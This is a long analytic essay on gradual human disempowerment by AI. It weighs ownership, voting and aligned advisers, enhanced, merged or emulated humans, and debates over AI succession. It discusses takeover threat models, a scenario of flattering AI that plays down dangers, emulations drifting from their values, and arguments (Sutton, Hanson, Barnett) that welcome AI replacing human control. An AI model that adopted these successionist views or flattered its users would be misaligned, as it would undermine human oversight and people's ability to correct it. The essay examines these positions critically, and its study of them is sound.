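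Whether the firm keeps even one reviewer depends largely on who pays for mistakes. She catches one mistake every two days, so counting only those catches, she earns her wages only if a mistake costs the firm more than $800. A wrongly refused claim mainly hurts the customer, and the firm may ignore that harm unless a court or regulator makes it pay. Hendrycks also expects firms to drop their checks after months or years in which nothing has needed correcting. Such a period is some evidence that the AI is reliable, but weak evidence about mistakes that happen once in 100,000 decisions.

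### Ownership, taxes and votes

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people might keep their influence through what they own. If AI does all the work but earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than half and give the money to people. Davidson accepts that wealth would become much more concentrated because only a small fraction of people own much capital. He guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

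One answer is that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but a person who lives entirely on investments or benefits has no other income. Formal ownership can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. However, English kings lost their power partly by force. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649 and drove out another in 1688, which weakens this example as evidence for a peaceful, unnoticed handover.

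Mohseni's model shows more exactly when being useful would protect people. It considers an AI that doesn't care about people and bargains with them over resources. If the AI could produce a fraction $\theta$ of its output without them, it will give up at most a share $1-\theta$ to keep their help. Suppose AI makes resources in human hands $s$ times as productive. With the formula Mohseni uses, people then need a share of $1/s$ to be as well off as they were before AI. Both sides can gain from the bargain only if

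$$1-\theta>\frac{1}{s}$$

If $s$ is 5, people need 20% of resources, and a bargain can provide this only while the AI would lose more than 20% of its output without people. If it would lose just 5%, people would also have to be able to inflict losses, for example through the law, of more than 15% of what the AI could produce. If AI stays a tool, the same reasoning applies to whoever controls it, and the rest of humanity would be bargaining with them.

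Economic growth helps people, because they need a smaller share of resources when those resources produce more. But an AI that needed nothing from people and didn't care about them would have no reason to leave them even 1%. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI will become steadily more independent. If people keep finding new work that AI can't do, AI's need for them could continue to protect them.

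People can vote whether or not their work is needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on this to answer worries about disempowerment. It argues that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes can help those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they regard limits on AI as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and a country that adopts strict rules alone may fall behind. Votes are therefore likely to protect people best if governments agree on common rules while they can still enforce them.

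### AI that works for its users

Well-aligned AI could warn people before they gave up too much control. Davidson points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If each had a truthful and highly capable AI adviser, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have every reason to cooperate. Ordinary people could have AI representatives too.

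Good advice doesn't remove the pressure to compete, though. Two insurers might have truthful advisers who warn that dropping human review is dangerous, and each might drop it anyway for fear that the other would do so first. The advisers could help them negotiate, but the firms would still need an enforceable contract or law. Davidson thinks this is achievable because there are few leading companies and states, and they deal with each other repeatedly.

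It also matters whom the AI serves. A ministry's AI might faithfully pursue the ministry's targets without serving the minister or the public. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every system could follow its instructions while society still drifted away from what people want.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading companies and several rival groups of countries compete, and many customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers. These customers take warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their status. The flattering AI would not seek power and would give its users much of what they asked for, so whether it counts as well aligned depends on whether alignment means satisfying people's immediate wishes or their considered interests. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected. It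 seems to be the strongest form of the argument, because people already choose entertainment and news they later regret.

### Time to react

A slow loss of control gives people time to respond, and more time if organisations adopt AI over decades, as the "normal technology" view expects. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises writers on gradual disempowerment for leaving out this response and describing only feedback that makes matters worse, not feedback that holds the process back. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, perhaps long before AI can replace them. Jedlička uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to walk through.

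This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The ability to resist can also decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that every time an institution bypasses human judgement, it becomes less able to use that judgement later. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and students will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If the insurer dismissed its reviewer, it could hire another within weeks, but getting human review back would take much longer if nobody had trained as a reviewer for 15 years.

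*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose the ability to change the objectives and rules behind the decisions they delegate, and have no realistic way of getting it back. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping that ability, which is not disempowerment. By this standard, a government that lets AI process its tax returns has not lost control if it can still change the tax law and replace the system.

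Governments have also kept people in charge of other dangerous technologies. Airlines could save money by flying with one pilot or none, since autopilots handle most of a normal flight, but the law still requires two pilots on large passenger jets. The rule applies to every airline, so following it puts none at a disadvantage. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

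Nuclear weapons are an easier case than AI, because few countries have them and no company profits from automating a launch. The two-pilot rule is a closer comparison, since it has lasted for decades even though airlines would save money by flying with one pilot. But an inspector can check it by counting the people in the cockpit. A law requiring "human review" of insurance claims would be much harder to enforce, and the firm with one reviewer for 5,000 decisions might say it complied.

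### What the figures for 2025 and 2026 measure

The best recent data concern income, and they show workers' share falling. Labour's share of what American businesses produce fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share was 53.7% one quarter earlier and 63.9% in early 2000, and the new figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A separate measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. The Main Street Independent (2026), in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*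 (International Business Times, 2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share.

AI can't have caused most of this decline. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) quotes Federal Reserve official Michael Barr, who dates its start to 2001. The fall of 0.9 points in one quarter is fast compared with an average of about 0.4 points a year since 2000, but quarterly figures fluctuate, and profits can rise for many reasons. Crosby also notes that unemployment was relatively low. Employers were still hiring people to do most of the work, even though workers received a smaller share of the proceeds.

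These figures measure wages and profits, so they are only indirect evidence about influence. People with less income have less say over what companies produce. But a firm might pay its workers a smaller share of what it earns and still be unable to function without them, and a strike would then be as powerful as before.

Evidence about delegation is more relevant, but there is much less of it. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI translated a program of roughly 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. Reading that much code at 300 lines an hour would take one person about ten months of full-time work. Engineers can test the translation automatically, so they can still reject it, but few of them will have read it all. But staff at OpenAI and Google have typically given AI much shorter tasks than METR's tests would suggest.

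Studies of how people supervise AI are also limited. The experiments with doctors and fake hotel reviews measured whether people improved the AI's answers, but did not test whether they could have changed its goals or stopped it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, addresses influence more directly. It distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it, and counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI agents alone. However, conversations with a chatbot can't show whether a company or government still controls the systems it runs.

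More direct measures are possible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its role in writing laws. Mohseni would measure how much of what AI needs, such as chips, power and maintenance, still requires human work. If that share fell while wages did not, people would be losing bargaining power before income figures showed it.

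## Whether enhanced, merged or emulated humans could keep control

If minds more capable than today's humans are going to direct technology, some people want those minds to start as humans. They propose making people more intelligent so they can make AI safe, merging people with AI, or copying trustworthy people into computers to work on AI or guard against it.

On current forecasts, enhanced, merged or emulated humans would arrive too late to keep control of technology. AI may outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while children selected as embryos today would not be researchers until the late 2040s. If AI development halted for decades, such humans could arrive in time. Even then, enhanced people might seize power for themselves, and copied or altered minds might gradually stop sharing other people's values.

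### Smarter people before smarter machines

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom argued for "competent humans first". He wanted genetic engineering and better institutions to make people more capable before they built superintelligent machines. He didn't expect enhanced people to keep up with those machines, because computers have far higher limits than any brain. He thought enhancement would bring the machines sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He accepted this because he wanted more competent people in charge when the machines arrived.

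In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell the feeling of having discovered how to make gold from actually knowing how. Chemistry developed despite the alchemists' mistakes, but one mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves. They also call humans "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest people share most of their basic motives with everyone else.

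Some advocates are already trying to speed this up. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic choice for parents, calls it one of the top few priorities for reducing AI risk (*A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*). The essay *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* proposes editing genes in the brains of living alignment researchers and then asking them to solve alignment.

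### Merging, or copying people who can be trusted

Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the passage and objects that a merger would also end humanity. Whether it would depends on what makes a mind human. By 2025 Altman was writing that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. His company Merge Labs and Musk's Neuralink both hope to link brains closely with AI.

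A merger might not need surgery. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Humanity's Next Leap* expects it to come mostly through wearable devices, such as earphones that pick up brain signals. The essay warns that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try to merge.

An emulation might have human values from the start, because it would be a copy of a human brain. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests copying people who are unusually intelligent and ethical, and having the copies design safe AI. He expects emulations to be easier to check than AI, because psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to recognise dangerous tendencies in people. Small copying errors might also do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances. A bad emulation probably couldn't take over at once, because it would be one human-level mind among billions.

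### Which would arrive first

| What has to arrive | Forecast | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | Some research still needs people |
| Researchers selected as embryos with today's genetic scores | 2047 to 2052 | Children selected in 2027 have to grow up and train |
| Adults born with tens or hundreds of edited variants | About 2075 | The editing may take 30 years to develop |
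| Implants or treatments that make adults much more intelligent | No firm date, probably decades | Nobody knows a method, and each trial is slow |
| First human emulation, not of a particular person | Late 2040s at best, possibly near 2100 | Scanning, and learning how neurons change |
| Emulation of a chosen person | No date | It needs that person's memories and character |
| Emulation developed with the help of human-level AI | At least six months after that AI, probably over a year | Preparing tissue and testing on animals |

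Even if the AI Futures Project's forecast were almost 20 years too early, AI would still arrive before the first selected researchers. Those researchers would have gained only six or seven IQ points on average, too few to put many of them beyond Einstein.

Enhancing adults avoids the wait for genetically enhanced children to grow up, but it may not be faster. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, notes that geneticists can learn from people already alive, while someone testing a brain treatment might wait a year for a single result. Animals are little help, because no test of animal intelligence carries over well to humans. The number of electrodes in an implant might need to increase tenfold several times, and each increase could take years. Benson-Tilsen would have some hope for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but nobody has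 started one.

Some people have been much more optimistic about emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) records a talk in which Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. By late 2026 researchers had imaged about a millionth of a human brain in enough detail. The last row of the table comes from the essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which predicts that human-level AI will remove most of the intellectual work but not the laboratory work. This is the only row in which people are emulated soon, and it requires human-level AI to exist first.

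Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AI that could take over arrived within 15 years, but he doubts anyone should be confident that it will. He thinks today's models mostly copy skills from human data, and that people are still much better at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. AI's success in 2026 with unfamiliar games and open mathematical problems somewhat weakens this argument.

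He also argues that enhancement is worth pursuing even if it probably comes too late. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and enhanced people would make the world safe in 50 years. Making this happen in 40 years instead would prevent a catastrophe if the AI would have arrived in between. The chance of that is

$$0.95^{40}-0.95^{50}\approx5\%$$

With a 10% yearly chance, which Benson-Tilsen calls extremely aggressive, the benefit is about 1%. The AI Futures Project's figures are closer to 50% for the coming year. If the yearly chance stayed that high, the benefit would be less than one in a trillion, but people would have reason to lower their estimates if the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 failed. Enhancement therefore has almost no value unless the early forecasts are wrong or someone stops AI development.

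### If AI development stopped for decades

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their plan cannot run alongside AI development. They want AI companies shut down first, after which enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen adds that a halt should be used for longer-term work, and compares a halt without such work to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull.

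Suppose a halt began in 2027, parents selected embryos at once, and the children started research at 25 and needed ten years to solve alignment. The halt would have to last until 2062. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 49% chance of lasting the full 35 years. At 5% a year, that chance would be 17%. Larger genetic gains would need an even longer halt.

Enhancement might make a halt easier to maintain. If enhanced people produced the cures and inventions that AI companies promise, people would have less reason to take risks with AI. Benson-Tilsen presumes this effect would not be very large, because many people build AI for money or status. He also hopes enhanced people would find better ways to enforce a ban.

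A much shorter halt, perhaps a year or two, could be enough for emulation if governments stopped AI development once AI could help with the neuroscience but was not yet dangerous. That would require very good timing. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates a chance of about 1% that emulations prove useful for safety and the world agrees to such a halt. It also estimates that spending $100 million on emulation now would bring the first emulation only about nine days closer, because human-level AI would later redo most of the work. These are rough guesses, but even if the true figures were much higher, emulation would be useful only in a narrow set of circumstances.

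### A "rather sinister elite"

Vinge hoped in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI, but he wasn't convinced. He feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as a matter of life and death. He thought a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than one descended from animals that fought to survive.

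Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They admit that people could reasonably worry about a power grab, but think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. This might work for adult volunteers, but it fits the genetic route less well. Nobody can tell whether an embryo will be altruistic, so the institution would have to wait for the children to grow up before choosing among them.

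Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement available to as many people as possible. He thinks wisdom and good judgement are probably harder to raise than intelligence, so he would rely on chance to produce some people who have all three. Even a small average gain in intelligence would increase the number of highly intelligent people. About 135 in every 100,000 people have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained seven points and the spread stayed the same, about 570 would. Wide access would also prevent a small group from keeping the advantage to itself, though early users would still be years ahead.

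A reply to the forum post *New cause area* suggests offering free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accept moral enhancement, such as greater empathy. The commenter admits that it is hard to say who should define moral improvement. If a government defined it, it could use the programme to make people more obedient.

Intelligence also doesn't determine what people work on. *Genetic enhancement*, an essay in favour of the idea, concedes that a huge number of very smart people are already trying to build unaligned AI as quickly as possible. Enhanced people could join them, as Bostrom's argument implies. The plan then works only if extra intelligence helps alignment more than it helps other AI research. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would, because alignment needs insight more than money. But Kaplan says better algorithms mattered most in recent progress, which suggests that insight speeds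 up ordinary AI research as well. A halt would solve this problem too, as long as the enhanced people respected it.

### The slow half of a merged mind

Eth describes a version of the merger in which the person acts as the AI's limbic system, a part of the brain involved in emotion and motivation. The person would supply the wishes and the AI would carry them out. Apart from the difficulty of connecting the two, his main worry is that the person's thinking would limit the pair's speed, so a separate AI would overtake them.

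As in Licklider's partnership with a computer, the person's share of the work limits the pair's speed. A person who did 1% of the work would hold the pair to 100 times human speed. For the pair to compete with an AI that worked 1,000 times as fast as a human, the person's share would have to fall to 0.1%, or about two hours of a project that would take one person a year. Competition would push people to contribute even less.

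Kitamura reaches a similar result with a model in which AI's ability grows exponentially while the brain limits what an implant can add to a person's own decisions. If AI's ability grew tenfold a year, as effective compute does, doubling a person's capacity would delay the moment when AI overtook them by

$$\log_{10}2\approx0.3\text{ years}$$

That is less than four months, and even a tenfold gain would provide a delay of only a year. Ability probably grows more slowly than compute, so the actual delay might be longer, but it would still end unless the human part kept growing too.

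A defender of merging can reply that the person doesn't need to keep up with the AI. The owner of a company sets its aims without doing its work, and *Humanity's Next Leap* describes a future in which everyone heads a vast organisation of AI workers, limited mainly by the quality of their goals. This is a reasonable picture of control, but it doesn't require merging, because the owner could type the same orders on a keyboard. The AI would also still have to be aligned, since a close connection doesn't make its goals match the person's.

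A close connection might even weaken the person's control. The same essay imagines an AI that could describe its user's desires better than the user can, and point out connections between ideas that the user had missed. Such an AI could also plant a desire that the user then took for their own. People might also find it hard to refuse the technology. The essay expresses hope that anyone could opt out but doubt that markets alone would allow it, because people who stayed unmerged might be unable to compete.

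### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson applied standard economics to a world in which renting an emulation costs less than hiring a person. An employer could run as many copies of an excellent programmer as the hardware allowed. Each new copy would be worth running as long as it earned more than its computing cost, so copies would compete until wages barely covered that cost.

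Early emulations would be far too expensive to compete with most workers. At $40,000 an hour, one would cost several thousand times as much. If a dollar bought 1.5 times as much computation each year as the year before, and the software stayed the same, the cost would fall to $10 an hour in about 20 years. At that price, a person who needed $20 an hour to live could not compete.

Foresight Institute's summary of Hanson's talk describes a world without hunger, pain or disease, in which emulations have beautiful virtual bodies but work long hours for subsistence wages. Most would be copies of the most productive humans. Despite their human origins, most would have little control, because an emulation with no savings would depend on the owner of its hardware, and an owner who paid more than necessary would lose business to one who didn't.

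The economy would also change which minds existed. Eth hopes that people would choose especially ethical humans to copy, but he admits that a market would select for profit much more strongly than for ethics. Developers would keep whichever alterations made emulations more profitable. Some of these changes could be good, since Hanson expects typical emulations to be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than people today, traits that would help make AI safe. But companies under such heavy competition might also treat safety as optional.

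All this requires emulations to arrive well before AI that can do the same work. Jacob Cannell told the 2023 workshop that emulation would make economic sense only if it cost no more than artificial general intelligence. A language model can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation might need several hours at $40,000 an hour. Hanson's economy therefore looks unlikely unless governments restrict AI and allow emulation. Hanson's argument about copies also applies to AI workers, because their owners can copy them until the price of their work falls to the cost of running them.

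### Values that change with time and alteration

Even a carefully chosen guardian might change. Suppose that in each year they live through, a person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning the values that led others to trust them. Over ten years, the chance is about 1%. An emulation running at five times human speed would live through 50 years in that time, so its chance would be about 5%. Hanson estimates that emulations might typically run 1,000 times as fast as people, far beyond what present chips could support. At that speed, an emulation would live through 10,000 years in ten calendar years and would almost certainly abandon those values.

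Emulations could add to the risk by modifying themselves. Eth expects them to do so, because software is easier to change than a brain, and each change could accidentally affect their values. He argues that they would want to avoid becoming someone they would now disapprove of. But even careful emulations might not notice such a change, just as people don't always notice when drugs change their personalities. Vinge thought that a mind that kept growing might eventually feel little for the person it had once been. If so, it might feel even less for other people.

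An emulation's supervisors could save a copy at the start, compare the later version with it, and go back to the copy if the two disagreed too much, which is impossible with a human official. But the copy would lack everything the emulation had learned since, and the supervisors would have to decide which changes were corruption and which were wisdom. They would also need effective control over a mind that might think much faster than they did.

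*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives reasons to doubt that emulations would be more trustworthy than AI. Researchers can test and inspect language models far more thoroughly than anyone has ever examined a brain, and even a perfect copy of a good person might behave badly in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. Defenders of emulation can answer that people have thousands of years of experience in judging one another, but that experience is with people who age, sleep and can't copy themselves, so it becomes a worse guide the more an emulation uses its advantages.

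### Would emulation research help or do harm?

Thirty researchers met at a Foresight Institute workshop partly to discuss whether more effort could produce emulations before unaligned AI. According to the workshop's report, they did not agree on whether the neuroscience might instead speed up AI without making it safer.

Bostrom had warned of this in 2014. He expected work on emulation to spill over into "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. He thought this undesirable because engineers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built. Eth agrees about the danger and describes safety as following a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a brain. AI unlike a brain is moderately safe, AI loosely based on one is less safe because it is messier and still lacks human compassion, and an accurate emulation is safest. Research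 that stopped partway would leave the world with the least safe kind.

Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, goes further in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*. He argues that researchers would have to learn to emulate useful parts of the brain, such as the rules by which neurons learn, before they could emulate a whole one, and that AI companies would use those parts long before the full emulation was finished. He doubts that a large project could keep them secret. If researchers used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, the emulation might be intelligent but lack the human qualities that would justify trusting it.

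The usual reply is that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day. Benson-Tilsen agrees that the contribution has been small so far, but thinks this is because emulation research hasn't got far. Both could be right, since a small emulation project may be harmless even if the risk might grow as a project came close to success.

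Eth also disputes Bostrom's claim that emulation would add a dangerous step. Bostrom reasoned that people would eventually build more powerful AI anyway, so getting emulations first would mean surviving two transitions instead of one. Eth answers that emulated researchers could make the later transition safer. Let $r$ be the risk of catastrophe from building AI without emulations, $e$ the risk from introducing emulations, and $r'$ the risk from building AI with their help. Emulation first is safer if

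$$e+(1-e)\,r'<r$$

If $r$ were 20% and $e$ were 5%, emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to below about 16% to be worth it. That seems achievable if they are as careful and trustworthy as Eth hopes, but not if they compete in Hanson's economy.

AI's progress since then has changed the dispute. Bostrom preferred AI designed from mathematical principles, because its makers would have to understand it. Companies instead train large networks whose workings they only partly understand, so brain-inspired AI might not be much harder to understand than what already exists. Borrowing from the brain could still make AI more capable, since people learn from far fewer examples than today's models do. The benefit Eth hoped for has become less likely, because emulated researchers would probably arrive after the AI they were supposed to make safe.

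## Whether it would be bad for control to pass

People who propose keeping enhanced or emulated humans in charge assume that losing control to machines would be bad. But some researchers accept or even welcome succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the main force shaping the future, and see the machines as humanity's children. Opponents reply that people alive now could die or lose their say in what happens, that the successors might have no experiences, or that the successors' aims might be worthless by any human standard.

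These disputes mix up whether the successors would matter morally, whether what they did would be good, and whether anyone may impose the change on people who haven't agreed to it. The answers can differ, since a conscious AI might do terrible things, and a kind one might take over without people's consent. The best reason to keep control for now is that people can still hand it over later, but if they hand it over now, they probably couldn't take it back.

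### Moravec's artificial children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it. He reasoned that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and that culture still depends on people. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human DNA would be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without it.

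He did not consider this a tragedy. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said robots would no more mean human extinction than "a new generation of children" means the extinction of adults. But human children go on to have human children, which would stop if robots replaced people. The comparison also assumes that everyone alive gets to live out their life.

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a gentler transition. Robots do all the work, and taxes on robot companies pay for pensions, with the retirement age falling "towards birth". Only humans can vote, but the robots' makers build them to enjoy serving. Anyone who wants to become a machine without limits must give up their vote, pension and legal standing as a human, and leave Earth with a severance payment.

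People still formally govern the Earth in this scenario, but Moravec also expected the companies' superintelligences to study human psychology and nudge their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". If voters were that easy to steer, they would have little effective control.

### Sutton's four steps

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants people to prepare for succession and to think positively about it. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that it is inevitable:

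1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton also counts augmented humans as possible successors. Even if all four steps of his argument are right, they show only that succession will happen, and he accepts that it could turn out well or badly.

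Sutton has other reasons for optimism. He calls plants, animals and people "replicators" because they make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. He thinks that AI begins an age of design, in which intelligent beings understand what they create, and that people should be proud of starting it. That description doesn't fit current AI very well, because developers only partly understand the networks they train.

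Dwarkesh Patel accepted the four steps but disagreed with Sutton that they were reassuring. He pointed out that Nazis were human, yet people would worry about handing power to a generation of them. He added that a Russian who wanted the tsar gone would have been wise to ask what would come next. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning its whole future.

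Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But he agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with the first step of his argument, since if succession is inevitable because humanity can't make joint decisions, it will happen even to people who refuse it.

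### Hanson on strange descendants

Robin Hanson argues that people should expect to disagree with their descendants even without AI. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* assumes that human cultures can vary enormously, that they change at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than 50-fold in the next century or so. At 50 times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much cultural change as 1,000 years do now. Human descendants would then be "unaligned" too, and today's people might live to see them take charge.

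If Hanson is right, there is reason to worry about very fast change among humans too, but no less reason to worry about AI. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely to respect the property of "obsolete humans" than a whole changing world would be. One of his commenters thought he had left out a more important difference, that everyone dies in the AI scenario.

Most people who answered Hanson on Twitter feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans, because they presumed humans would share more of their values. He complained that they couldn't explain why humans would. A possible explanation is that future humans would probably still feel pain, fall in love and start life as helpless infants, whatever their culture taught them. An AI might share none of this with people unless its training supplied a substitute.

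Hanson thinks training will pass human values on to AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour, which for humans is now mostly culture. He argues that people are giving AI their own taste for love, laughter, art and law, and that AI will pass these on when it builds new AI. He therefore considers AIs "literally our descendants", and calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's descendants because they are strange.

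However, the prediction that AI will keep valuing love and law could be wrong if alignment fails. Evolution is also a poor guide to what people should do. It favours leaving as many descendants as possible, but few people who use contraception think they are doing something wrong.

Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that people in space will one day dominate. But the emigrants in his example would be humans who had chosen to go. *Why I am not a successionist* offers a rival analogy, in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with humans evolving from chimpanzees, which continued the chimpanzees' own line. It favours human descendants spreading slowly through space over handing the future to a better AI, but favours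 a worthy AI successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Hanson makes a charge similar to speciesism in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), where he describes fear of AI as "othering", the old habit of marking out a group for suspicion or domination. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that privileging human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective. He strongly disagrees with many people's values but still respects their autonomy and legal rights, and he would try to treat an advanced AI the same way.

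The charge is strongest against someone who would reject any AI successor, however conscious and good, simply because it wasn't human. The llama essay comes close to this view. A defender can say that people may care more about their own kind, as parents care more about their own children. But such loyalty has limits, since parents may not harm other children to give their own an advantage.

Most objections to succession don't depend on the successors' species. People can object to losing control without being prejudiced against whoever would gain it, just as tenants can resist eviction without being prejudiced against the next occupants. Someone who objects that the successors would feel nothing is objecting to their lack of consciousness, and would say the same of an unconscious being with human DNA. An objection to the successors' aims would apply equally to humans with those aims, as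 Patel's example of the Nazis shows.

Carlsmith's *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* takes a different lesson from Hanson. Carlsmith thinks people should be wary of anyone who seeks control over the whole future, and notes that both the humans and the AIs seek it in Yudkowsky's account of AI risk. This wariness is a good reason not to dictate every later generation's values, but it is an equally good reason not to let an AI dictate them.

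If AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, people also owe them decent treatment. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if AI systems merit moral consideration, avoiding both dangerous AI and mistreated AI would be extremely hard. Moravec's answer, to build robots that enjoy serving, would prevent some suffering, but many people would find it disturbing if someone engineered a human to enjoy serving.

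However, a right to decent treatment doesn't imply a right to rule. A six-year-old's pain matters as much as an adult's, but that doesn't mean six-year-olds should govern.

### Three imaginary successors

Each of these cases leaves a different question open.

| Successor | Does it matter morally? | Is what it does good? | Have people agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rich civilisation with no conscious beings | No, if only conscious beings matter | Impressive, but nobody is there to benefit | Perhaps |
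| Kind guardians who never ask | Perhaps | Yes, apart from the lack of consent | No |
| A successor chosen by free vote | Unknown | Unknown | The majority has |

In the first case, the last human dies peacefully of old age, and machines that never feel anything go on to fill the galaxy with cities, music and scientific discoveries. Someone who thinks beauty or knowledge is valuable in itself could still see some good in this. But anyone who thinks that things can go well or badly only for conscious beings must conclude that nearly everything of value is gone, even if every human had agreed to it.

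Consciousness could also make the outcome worse. A superintelligence that didn't care about suffering might create huge numbers of worker programs that felt pain, if pain were an efficient way to direct them. Vinge thought human extinction might not be the scariest possibility. He imagined humanlike minds in machines, some with single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital.

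Whether an AI obeys humans is weak evidence of whether it is conscious, since either an obedient or a disobedient AI could have a rich inner life or feel nothing. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people expect unaligned AI to lack value because they picture a paperclip maximiser.

Suppose that conscious, kind guardians take control. They cure diseases, end wars and give everyone a comfortable income, but they never ask what people want and would ignore a request to leave. This is hard to fault if only wellbeing matters, but many people in colonies wanted independence even when they expected foreign rule to make them richer, and they were not obviously confused. They wanted to make their own decisions, including some bad ones. In practice, the guardians might also be mistaken about what is good for people, and nobody could correct them.

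Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger writing for the research organisation Forethought, favours handing most high-stakes decisions to AI that reflects on moral arguments and changes its priorities in response. He thinks this would be much better than keeping human control or locking in today's values. Such an AI might well make better moral decisions than people, but that wouldn't give it permission to make them for everyone. It could earn some of that permission by explaining its reasons and giving control back if people asked.

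In the third case, the world votes on whether to hand over control permanently. If 6 billion adults voted and 70% said yes, 1.8 billion people would have said no. Children and later generations would have no vote. Democracies accept that minorities lose elections partly because those minorities can win later ones, but no later election could reverse this vote. The majority could also choose badly, because the successor it voted for could still have bad aims or no experiences.

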